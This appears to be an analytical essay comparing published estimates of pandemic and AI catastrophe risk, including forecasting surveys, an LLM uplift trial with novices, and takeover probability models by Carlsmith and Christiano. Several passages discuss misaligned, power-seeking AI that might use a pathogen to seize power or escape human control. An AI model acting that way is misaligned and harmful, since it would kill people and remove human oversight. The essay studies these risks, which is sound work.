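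*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) described mirror life as still "strictly hypothetical" in July 2026. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises policymakers to prevent its creation and to treat countermeasures and resilience only as "constrained contingencies". Snyder-Beattie also puts prevention first, but he is more hopeful about countermeasures. He thinks there is a decent chance that masks that filter out 99% of particles would be enough to keep people alive.

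### Why he works on biology and not AI

Snyder-Beattie doesn't claim that biology is a greater danger than AI. When he worked at the Oxford institute, everyone there was focused on AI and very few people were thinking about the worst biological outcomes. He estimates that fewer than 100 people now work full-time on strategies for those outcomes. He also thinks it is easier to make progress in biology, because stopping germs with physical barriers is simple compared with making AI safe.

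The third part of his argument is that AI is at most ten times as important as biology. His own example supports this only at his highest figure for biology. He supposes a 30% chance of extinction from AI, which is 10 times that figure and 30 times his lowest. With Ord's 10% for AI, the ratio would be between 3 and 10. Either way, one more person could plausibly achieve more in biosecurity if the field is small enough and its problems are tractable enough. Someone could accept this argument about where extra effort does the most good and still think 1% is too high for the risk from biology.

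Snyder-Beattie was trying to hire people when he gave the interview. He answered "Possibly" when Wiblin asked whether he might be a little biased towards getting them to join his field.

### How the estimate compares with his 2017 paper

Eight years earlier, Snyder-Beattie and Millett had extrapolated a risk of 0.02% a century from past attacks and wars. Snyder-Beattie's 1 to 3% is 50 to 150 times higher if "our lifetimes" means a century, and 100 to 300 times higher if it means 50 years.

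Most of that gap probably exists because the 2017 figure left out future advances in biotechnology, not because of a change of mind. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mentioned that the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of extinction at about 50%, due in large part to such advances. They excluded intuitions of that kind because they considered them far more contentious than a calculation from past events. In 2025 Snyder-Beattie gave his overall judgment, which includes such intuitions. It also covers mirror bacteria, and his 0.25% for them alone is 12 times the 2017 total.

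The two estimates also cover slightly different outcomes. The 2017 paper estimated the risk of extinction or permanent collapse, while the 2025 figure is for a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival, which might lead to neither. That makes the 2025 outcome somewhat more likely, but it can't explain a hundredfold difference unless humanity almost always avoids both extinction and permanent collapse after such a catastrophe.

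The higher estimate also changes the financial case for prevention. The 2017 paper calculated that preventing extinction would be good value even for a government that cares mainly about people alive today, provided the risk was above 0.01% a year. Its extrapolation from historical data gave about 0.0002% a year, far below that threshold, so a funder who trusts only that data has to count future generations to justify the spending. Spread over 50 years, 1 to 3% is roughly 0.02 to 0.06% a year, which is high enough to justify the spending without counting them.

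### 80,000 Hours' range

*Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, the 2026 version of an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing a career, gives a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The organisation attributes the range to "some researchers" and doesn't say where in it the true risk is likely to be. It adds that reasonable people will reach different conclusions.

The profile's notes list estimates both above and below its range. Ord's is about three times the top of the range, and Fodor's 0.0002% is one-fiftieth of the bottom. 80,000 Hours relies most on the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, and calls the tournament's figures the best it has seen. This seems to be because the tournament asked both subject experts and people with a good forecasting record, while most of the other estimates came from one or two authors.

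The superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 0.01% for engineered pathogens and 0.0018% for natural ones. The biorisk experts' medians were 1% and 0.01%. Williams notes that the organisers did not ask for written reasons on these questions, in case the answers contained dangerous ideas. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their views on long-term risk, so their accuracy gives little help in choosing between 0.01% and 1%.

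The ends of 80,000 Hours' range match the two groups' medians for engineered pathogens. Further down the page, however, the range for extinction starts at one in 50,000. That is close to the superforecasters' median for natural pathogens, so this second range probably combines answers to two different questions. For engineered pandemics, one in 10,000 is the better lower figure.

A hundredfold range can still help guide a career, because the upper end largely determines the average. If someone thinks each end is equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.5%. Halving the upper figure would cut that almost in half, while replacing the lower one with zero would hardly change it. The case for treating biology as a leading risk therefore depends heavily on whether the experts' 1% is credible. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that experts who don't work on catastrophic risks might give lower figures.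 Coefficient Giving is also 80,000 Hours' largest funder, so Snyder-Beattie's estimate and this range come from closely connected organisations.

In its profile, 80,000 Hours also sees no clear upper limit on how deadly a pandemic someone with enough skill and money could create. It guesses that deliberate attacks are more dangerous than accidents, even though a disastrous accident seems more likely. Aviation is a loose analogy, since accidents kill far more people than terrorism does, but the deadliest event involving planes was an attack. The analogy supports the idea that malice makes the worst cases worse, but it doesn't show that they could cause extinction.

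### AI ranks higher but gets no share

80,000 Hours considers AI a somewhat more pressing problem than pandemics, though probably not "massively" more. It thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and that fewer people and institutions are working to prevent one from AI. But it also says that biosecurity has better-established methods, and that the danger from AI is more speculative, whereas everyone knows from experience that pandemics can kill on a large scale. It gives no probability for AI in this comparison.

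The profile also describes how AI could increase the biological risk. Language models may make it easier to create dangerous pathogens, and specialised design tools could help people who are already skilled. AI models have outperformed most expert virologists on tests about complex laboratory work, and the profile notes that the models tested are now several generations out of date. An AI system outside human control might also use a pathogen to threaten people or seize power.

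80,000 Hours doesn't estimate AI's share of its range, and the tournament's forecasts don't provide a way to calculate it. Forecasters gave one probability for engineered pathogens and another for natural ones, without saying how much lower either would be without AI. They answered in 2022 and underestimated how fast AI would improve. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved, and experts gave 24.6%. Their biological forecasts may therefore have allowed for too little help from AI, if they allowed for any. If some experts included pathogens released by an AI in their 1%, as Williams suggested, 80,000 Hours' biological range includes part of the risk that it ranks separately under AI.

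## Forecasts of what AI adds to the risk of human-caused epidemics

The researchers who have quantified AI's contribution to biological risk chose a disaster much smaller than extinction, a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. They estimate its probability with and without some AI ability, and the difference is what AI adds. Some of these forecasts imply that AI could make such an epidemic at least five times as likely. However, a 2025 laboratory trial found that the AI models of the time gave beginners much less practical help than most forecasters had expected.

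### From 0.3% to 1.5% a year

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Some had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, so they may have been more worried than the average biologist. Still, the group was much larger than the group of seven biorisk experts behind the XPT's extinction figure.

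The median expert gave a probability of 0.3%. Participants then reconsidered their forecasts under thirteen scenarios, each assuming that language models had reached a particular ability by early 2026. In one scenario, a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with laboratory experiments. The median expert's forecast for 2028 rose to 1.5% under that scenario. Several other abilities raised the forecast by about as much.

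Individual forecasts vary widely around these medians. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey in which 77 people answered almost the same question. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasts were below 0.005% and another quarter were above 1%, so even the middle half covered a 200-fold range.

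Experts in the 2025 study also estimated how much safeguards would help. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and stopped users from tricking the models into ignoring their safety rules, and if the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase from AI.

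The 0.4% forecast is encouraging, but it applies only if safeguards work and governments enforce them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in early 2026 that US law didn't require anyone to screen DNA orders, although two senators had just introduced a bill that would.

### What the 0.3% means now

The 0.3% is unconditional, so it includes whatever help the experts expected from AI by 2028 and is not an estimate of the risk without AI. They didn't expect the ability in the virology scenario to arrive by then. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median respondent thought language models wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030.

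OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risk, found this by comparing the model's score with those of five teams of virologists. AI had probably also gained another ability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

Combining conditional estimates in the usual way gives, for any one forecaster:

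0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the chance that AI reaches the ability by early 2026, and r is the risk in 2028 if it doesn't. Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 20%. If the forecaster put q at 5% (an invented figure), r would be about 0.24%. Now that AI has the ability, the forecaster's answers imply a risk of 1.5%, which would mean the 0.3% was out of date almost as soon as the experts gave it.

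But when Parry and colleagues ran their survey in late 2025, after o3 had passed the test, the median was still 0.3%, so replacing 0.3% with 1.5% would be too simple. The comparison isn't exact, because the panel had a different mix of people and the question also counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage. Some forecasters may also not have known about o3's score. Even so, the result suggests that forecasters worried less about the ability once AI had it than when it was hypothetical.

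They may have been right to react that way. A high score on a virology test matters for this risk mainly if it means the model can help someone do the work, and the experts who answered 1.5% presumably thought it would mean that.

### What happened in the laboratory

The non-profit Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked without human help on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used can't reproduce by itself.

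Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

We can learn little about small effects from a trial with so few successes. Active Site explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the language-model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

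On the individual tasks, however, people with language models had higher success rates in four of the five and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled these results and estimated that language models made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence against a very large effect on the average beginner, but it doesn't show whether the true effect is modest or zero.

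AI helps beginners far more with computer work than with hands-on work. Zhang (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The contrast supports the point in *Omniscience is Not Omnipotence* that knowledge is not the main obstacle. In the hands-on trial, both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone makes a manual skill easier to learn.

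Some of the gap may come from how people used the models. Zhang found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them. In the laboratory trial, two-fifths of the language-model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model work out what had gone wrong. More experienced users might therefore have done better, but on the one task Hong and colleagues checked, the participants who used the models most were not noticeably more successful.

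Active Site made the trial easier than a real attack by giving participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the trial was also harder in some ways, because participants had only eight weeks and couldn't ask anyone for advice or study at home. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from leading models. The results also reflect the models available in mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since.

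### How the trial changed the forecasts

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
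| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference could be partly chance. The typical forecaster expected language models to more than double the success rate.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 didn't change it and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

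Only part of that fall can be attributed to AI looking less helpful. Beginners without AI had also done worse than forecasters expected, which is a reason to lower the estimated risk whether or not AI adds anything.

The forecasts also moved much closer together. This may be because the new information built consensus, as Parry and colleagues suggest. Four months of debate had hardly moved the forecasts in the XPT, so one concrete result may persuade people better than a long argument. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and people sometimes move towards the group without learning anything new. The narrower range doesn't show that the median is more accurate.

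Forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of the group without them. It was 1.3% if half the participants succeeded.

A fivefold gain in skill therefore only slightly more than doubles the risk. That makes sense if beginners account for only part of it. Suppose that they contribute 0.1% of the original 0.3% a year, that AI multiplies their share by five, and that it leaves the rest unchanged:

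0.1% × 5 + 0.2% = 0.7%

The forecasters didn't give this breakdown, and other splits are possible if AI also helps people with more experience. But some of the risk clearly comes from elsewhere. For instance, Parry and colleagues count accidental releases as human-caused, and teaching beginners may barely change how often professional laboratories have accidents.

Forecasters didn't expect such a dramatic result. Their median prediction for the language-model group was a 7% success rate in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. It is hard to say whether to trust these predictions, because forecasters in these surveys have underestimated how quickly AI would do well on tests and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory.

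### Lone attackers

Luca Righetti co-wrote the 2025 study and helped run the trial. He has also published his own estimate of the risk of attacks by individuals and very small groups, excluding states, larger organisations and accidents, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He estimates how many people could carry out such an attack, how many would try and how often they would succeed, and combines these figures into an annual probability.

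Righetti puts the chance that such an attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15% a year, which could rise to 1.0% with help from more capable AI. The higher figure applies if AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps produce attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. Righetti assumes that nobody introduces further safeguards.

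His 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% for the lower figure and from 0.15% to 13% for the higher one. Much of the uncertainty is about matters that affect both figures, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic. Someone who thinks there are very few such people should lower both, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year without the extra AI help and 0.6% with it. These are reasonably close to Righetti's result, though his numbers may have influenced theirs.

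The models in the 2025 trial probably didn't meet Righetti's first condition. They produced no measurable increase in the share of beginners who completed the core tasks, and Active Site considers the virus in the trial simpler to build than influenza. But the trial was too small to settle the matter. At the top of its 95% range for the main result, language models would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17% (a factor of 2.62), a gain of just over ten percentage points.

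A model has met the test-score condition behind the 1.5% estimate, but the best evidence from mid-2025 is that models fell short of the practical help assumed in the 1.0% estimate. Neither estimate is a measurement of the current risk.

### AI's share of the risk

The attributable fraction is the share of a risk that would vanish if one cause were absent. If p1 is the risk with a given AI ability and p0 is the risk without it, then:

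attributable fraction = (p1 − p0) / p1

AI's share of the risk is (1.5 − 0.3) / 1.5, or 80%, in the 2025 study's virology scenario. It is (1.0 − 0.15) / 1.0, or 85%, in Righetti's estimates for lone attackers.

| Forecast | p0, a year | p1, a year | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI matches top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: half of non-experts can make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 76% |
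| The same, with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% | 25% |
| Parry and colleagues: fivefold gain in a repeated trial | 0.3% | 0.7% | 57% |
| Righetti: lone attackers | 0.15% | 1.0% | 85% |
| Righetti's reviewers: lone attackers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 83% |

The 80% is the share of expected epidemics that would not happen without the ability, if the ability does raise the risk to 1.5%. It is not AI's share of the risk today. If the trial is a good guide to what models could do for beginners in mid-2025, AI's share then was probably much smaller.

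The lower figure in each pair isn't quite the risk in a world without AI either. If the risk without the virology ability was 0.24%, as in the earlier example, the fraction would be 84%. In the safeguards row, screening DNA orders would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the proper p0 is below 0.3% and AI's share is above 25%.

AI's share also depends on which epidemics are counted. Righetti's 85% applies only to those caused by lone attackers, the people he expects AI to help. Suppose all other human-caused epidemics add another 0.15% a year, which would bring his lower figure up to the experts' 0.3%, and AI has no effect on them. AI would then raise the total from 0.3% to 1.15%, and its share would be 74%.

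Righetti worked on both the 80% and the 85% estimates, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped with the survey for his report, so the two estimates support each other less than independent ones would.

### From epidemics to existential catastrophe

These studies are about disasters far smaller than an existential catastrophe. Even the top of Righetti's 90% range for the death toll of a successful attack, 10 million, is about 0.12% of humanity. The studies therefore don't support multiplying Ord's one in 30 by 80% to conclude that AI contributes about 2.7 percentage points of existential risk through engineered pandemics.

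To convert the risk of a human-caused epidemic into a risk of existential catastrophe, we would need the probability that such an epidemic becomes existential. The published estimates imply very different values for this probability. The table shows the value each estimate implies if the chance of an epidemic is a constant 0.3% or 1.5% a year.

| Existential estimate | If the epidemic risk is 0.3% a year | If it is 1.5% a year |
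|---|---|---|
| Ord: 1 in 30 over a century | 1 in 9 | 1 in 44 |
| XPT biorisk experts: 1% by 2100 | 1 in 23 | 1 in 120 |
| XPT superforecasters: 0.01% by 2100 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Fodor: 0.0002% over a century | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 750,000 |

Ord's estimate includes permanent collapse, while the other three cover only extinction. It is hard to believe that one in nine epidemics of this size would permanently ruin humanity's future. Someone who accepts both Ord's figure and the 0.3% forecast for 2028 should therefore expect epidemics to become much more frequent or much deadlier later in the century. Ord expects the danger to grow, but the epidemic forecasts cover a single year, so they can't be used to test that view.

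Even a reliable value for this chance wouldn't be enough, because the epidemics that AI adds may be more or less dangerous than the others. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 human-caused epidemics would become existential catastrophes without the new AI ability, and that the ability raises the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

| Danger of the extra epidemics | Existential risk a year | AI's share |
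|---|---|---|
| None can become existential | 0.0003% | 0% |
| The same as the others | 0.0015% | 80% |
| Ten times as likely to become existential | 0.0123% | 98% |

The same forecast of epidemics is compatible with AI accounting for anywhere from none to almost all of the existential risk. AI's share could even be negative if AI improved vaccines and early detection enough to outweigh the harm.

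The top row might be close to the truth if AI mainly helps beginners copy known viruses. More people copying them would cause more epidemics but wouldn't make the worst one much worse. The bottom row is more plausible if AI helps skilled teams create something new. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths from lone attackers rises from 14,000 a year if AI met his two conditions to 50,000 if it could also help them identify new viruses capable of causing an epidemic.

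### Skilled teams and new pathogens

There is much less evidence about skilled users than about novices. In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti writes that the trial directly addressed only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Studying whether AI helps expert teams with new designs would be much harder. Researchers would have to recruit experts, decide what counts as success at something nobody has done before, and supervise work that might be dangerous.

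Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A resentful virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same AI. But the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedicine, and biological attacks remain extremely rare, so lack of skill is evidently not the only thing preventing them.

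All these forecasts are about language models, which mostly make existing knowledge easier to find and use. Transformer distinguishes them from biological design tools such as AlphaFold, which are currently difficult for non-specialists to use. Moulange expects AI agents to start running these tools for people over the next few years, which would make it harder to separate help for beginners from help with new designs.

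The technology has also advanced since the surveys. Guerra (2026) wrote in September, in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, that scientists had recently used AI to produce novel viruses, and argued that there was still time to build several layers of defence. This is more directly relevant to new pathogens than the trial is, but it doesn't give a probability that anyone will make one capable of causing a catastrophe.

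Work published later in 2026 has not closed the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a June survey of 272 experts in 37 countries, asked how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk might do over five years, but its categories are broader than biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) notes that the estimates for each stage of a biological attack remain structured expert judgments, because there are no past attacks of this kind to check them against. It adds that the field still lacks a survey that covers every stage from a stated baseline and has been validated by experts across several AI companies. A consortium led by the research group FAR.AI is working on the problem.

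## AI catastrophe estimates that include biological ones

The epidemic forecasts estimate biological risk and how much AI adds to it. Other people publish a single probability for all AI catastrophes, which can include a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help or that an AI system starts itself. Very few of them say how much of their figure is biological.

### The Ragnarök questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events and see everyone's combined forecast. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) breaks the risk of a global disaster into three questions. The first is whether the world's population will fall by at least 10% in any period of five years or less before 2100, which is the same threshold that the XPT used. The second is whether, if that happens, a failure of AI will be the cause. The third is whether a catastrophe caused by AI would reduce the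 population by 95% or more. Multiplying the three answers gives the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale:

P(AI kills at least 95%) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, if there is a catastrophe) × P(at least 95% die, if AI is the cause)

An entry in a 2023 essay contest, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, quotes the answers from May of that year, which were 38%, 46% and 68%:

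38% × 46% = 17% for a global catastrophe caused by AI

17% × 68% = 12% for one that kills at least 95% of people

All three forecasts have fallen since then. Forecasters put the first question, Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), at 35% in late 2025. By mid-2026, the Metaculus forecasts were 25% for the second question and 30% for the third. By this method, the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 95% of people is now 2.6%, less than a quarter of the 2023 figure.

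Metaculus has matching questions about biotechnology. In mid-2025, its forecasters gave a 23% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurred, biotechnology or bioengineered organisms would cause it. In 2026, they gave a 7% chance that a biological catastrophe would kill 95% or more of humanity.

| | AI | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2100, from any cause | 35% | 35% |
| Chance that this is the cause | 25% | 23% |
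| Implied chance of a catastrophe from this cause | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Chance that such a catastrophe kills at least 95% | 30% | 7% |
| Implied chance of at least 95% dead | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Metaculus forecasters think AI and biotechnology are about equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI is more than four times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Their 8.1% for biotechnology is ten times the 0.8% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for engineered pathogens, and nearly three times the biorisk experts' 3%. The 0.6% isn't an estimate of extinction, because killing 95% of people would leave about 400 million alive.

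### How solid the Metaculus figures are

Individual forecasts vary a lot. In mid-2025, the middle half of answers about AI's share ran from 10% to 50%. In late 2024, Metaculus's combined forecast for the chance that an AI catastrophe kills 95% or more of people was 45%, and the middle half of answers ran from 13% to 86%. Combining the 35% with the low end of both ranges gives 35% × 10% × 13%, or about 0.5%, and using the high ends gives about 15%. Answers about biotechnology's share varied less, with half between 15% and 35%.

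Different people also answered different questions, so the products in the table may not match what any single forecaster believes. The question about AI's share had 468 forecasters, and the one about biotechnology's had 222. Some of the fall since 2023 may come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds. An aggregate that gave more weight to forecasters with good track records was already much lower in September 2023, at about 6% for an AI catastrophe and 1.5% for a biotechnological one. The questions run until 2100, so most of the forecasters will never learn how they scored.

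The shares for separate causes don't add up neatly either. AI and biotechnology together account for 48%, climate change and geoengineering for 10%, natural pandemics for 9% and nanotechnology for 2.5%. Tamay (2021) later added a question about "other risks" to the *Ragnarök Question Series*. It stands at 20.6% but has only 33 forecasters. These shares total about 90% without nuclear war, and an earlier tally that included it came to 132%.

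A total above 100% could mean that forecasters count some disasters under two causes, that different people answered each question, or that some forecasters expect more than one catastrophe before 2100. We can't tell which from the total alone.

The wording allows a disaster to be counted twice. A catastrophe counts as an AI catastrophe if it results principally from the deployment of an AI system. That seems to cover an AI that decides on its own to release an engineered pathogen, but the biotechnology question also covers such a disaster because it asks about catastrophes due to bioengineered organisms. If a terrorist group made the pathogen with advice from a chatbot, forecasters would have to decide for themselves whether the chatbot was the principal cause. The 8.8% for AI therefore includes some biological catastrophes, some of which may also be included in the 8.1% for biotechnology.

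### An essay that splits AI catastrophe in two

The contest essay goes further than Metaculus by separating disasters in which people lose control of AI from those in which they keep it. It argued that Open Philanthropy, which ran the contest, was paying too much attention to loss of control and too little to other AI dangers, especially nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse.

All their figures assume that people develop AGI by 2070, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional. The entrants began with Metaculus's 17% for an AI catastrophe and divided it by 65%, their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070:

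17% / 65% = 26%

This division is right only if every AI catastrophe before 2100 would happen in a world that had AGI by 2070. The probability of catastrophes from weaker AI, or from AGI that arrives after 2070, should first be subtracted from the 17%. If these made up a quarter of the 17%, the 26% would fall to about 20%, and all the figures that follow would fall by the same proportion.

Next, the entrants drew a tree of scenarios with four forks: whether competition to build AI is intense or mild, whether AI improves quickly or slowly once it reaches human level, whether one system dominates or several coexist, and whether AI is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its operators want. That gives 16 kinds of scenario. For instance, they gave intense competition a 60% chance, fast improvement a 50% chance if competition is intense, several coexisting systems a 40% chance after that,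 and misaligned AI an 80% chance after all three:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 9.6% of AI catastrophes

For each kind of scenario, they estimated how often the catastrophe would involve loss of control. Their estimates ranged from 1%, for a world with mild competition and a single aligned AI that improved slowly, to 70%, for a world like the one in the example. They then estimated how often humanity would fail to recover. The results below are averaged over the whole tree.

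| | Loss of control | Other AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI catastrophes | 35% | 65% |
| Chance that humanity never recovers | 63% | 35% |
| Share of all AI catastrophes that are permanent and of this kind | 22% | 23% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 5.7% | 6.0% |

The last row is the row above it multiplied by 26%. In this model, loss of control is less common than the alternatives but more likely to be permanent, so the two kinds are almost equal.

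The last two figures probably agree so closely by coincidence, since every fork involves a guess. The entrants used single numbers throughout and note that ranges might change their conclusion. The more useful result is that people who take loss of control seriously can still attribute half of the existential risk from AI to other causes.

The entrants also thought it reassuring that their total of 11.7% was close to Metaculus's 12%, but it shouldn't be, because they had built their total from the same Metaculus forecasts. Their total also applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, whereas Metaculus's figure has no such condition. Without the condition, their total would be about 65% of 11.7%, or 7.6%, if AI poses no risk in worlds without AGI by then.

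### Where pandemics are in that split

The 6.0% covers pandemics, nuclear war, other new weapons, propaganda that destroys people's ability to cooperate, permanent totalitarian rule, and a future in which humanity survives but achieves far less than it could have. The entrants don't give a separate figure for any of these dangers.

At most, engineered pandemics account for the whole 6.0%. Their probability without the AGI condition would then be 65% of 6.0%, or 3.9%, slightly above Ord's 3.3% for all engineered pandemics. If they accounted for a quarter of the 6.0% (a share chosen only for illustration), the probability would be about 1%. Even 1% would be a large part of Ord's figure, so adding his estimate for engineered pandemics to the essay's total for AI could count many of the same disasters twice.

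The upper limit leaves out some biological catastrophes because the entrants assign disasters with mixed causes to loss of control. Their example is a misaligned, power-seeking AI that damages people's judgment until they start a nuclear war. By the same rule, a pandemic caused by a runaway AI would count toward the 5.7% rather than the 6.0%, so both figures include biological deaths.

The entrants' figures for permanence are also debatable. In every scenario, they assume at least a 20% chance that humanity wouldn't recover from an AI catastrophe that didn't involve loss of control, partly because they think engineered pandemics and nuclear war would be so devastating. They think the death of 95% of people would be enough to end civilisation, since survivors couldn't reach any fossil fuels without heavy machinery. Metaculus forecasters give only a 7% chance that a biological catastrophe would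 kill that many. The entrants could reply that pandemics made with AGI would be worse than average, but those pandemics would have to be about three times as likely to kill 95% of people to match the entrants' 20% minimum.

A commenter named David thought the essay was wrong about engineered pandemics. He said it was unclear how a pandemic made with AI would differ from those people already prepare for, and that early detection, quarantine and fast vaccine production would help against both. One of the entrants doubted that such a pandemic would resemble natural ones and thought there was a real risk that AI would help create highly novel strains. The essay argues that attackers would have a large advantage over defenders. Neither side gave a number. The entrants admitted that they should have spoken to some researchers and relied less on reading.

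### Carlsmith's narrower estimate

Some researchers avoid much of this confusion by stating what their figure covers. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The catastrophe Carlsmith has in mind requires six things to happen, and he estimates a probability for each and multiplies them, as Fodor did for engineered pandemics. First, people become able to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks. Second, they have strong reasons to build such systems. Third, they find it much harder to make safe ones than to make unsafe ones that still look attractive enough to use. Fourth, some of the systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth,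 this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith calls this "a very specific type of worry" and says AI might cause an existential catastrophe in many other ways. His estimate can include AI-initiated biological catastrophes, in which a power-seeking AI uses a pathogen against people. It doesn't include purely AI-enabled ones, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI to make a pathogen, because the AI in that case isn't seeking power for itself.

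His 10% includes outcomes in which people permanently lose control of their future but go on living. Readers therefore couldn't treat all of it as a risk of being killed, even if they knew how likely an AI was to use a pathogen against humanity.

Carlsmith and the contest entrants also disagree more than they seem to. His figure is nearly twice their 5.7% for all loss of control, even though it should be lower because it covers a narrower set of disasters and doesn't assume AGI. The entrants list his figure as one that "compares well" with theirs.

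### Christiano's takeover and other deaths

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a more detailed breakdown in 2023. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces his numbers. They cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so the period has no fixed start date.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
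|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| Humanity's future is irreversibly ruined, in total | 46% |

The total is 22% + 9% + 15%. Takeover deaths aren't added separately because every takeover already counts as ruining the future, even if most people survive.

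Two of these rows could include deaths from pathogens. The 11% would cover a pathogen used in a takeover, and the 9% would cover one used by terrorists or armies. The 9% is the closest figure in this literature to an estimate of AI-enabled mass death from all weapons together. It also includes nuclear and conventional war, and Christiano doesn't divide it further. On his numbers, the chance that most people die in an engineered pandemic soon after powerful AI arrives could be anywhere from close to zero to 20%.

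Christiano moves casually from mass death to extinction. In one place the 9% is the chance that more than half of all people die, but in the total that Young reproduces, it is labelled "additional extinction probability". Those are very different outcomes for a pandemic. A disease that killed 60% of humanity would leave more than three billion people, and even the 2008 Oxford survey implies only a one in five chance of extinction after an engineered pandemic with a billion deaths. Christiano later said he had been imprecise, though he thought the two probabilities were fairly close. If only one in five of these disasters were permanent, the 9% would contribute 1.8 percentage points and his total would fall to about 39%.

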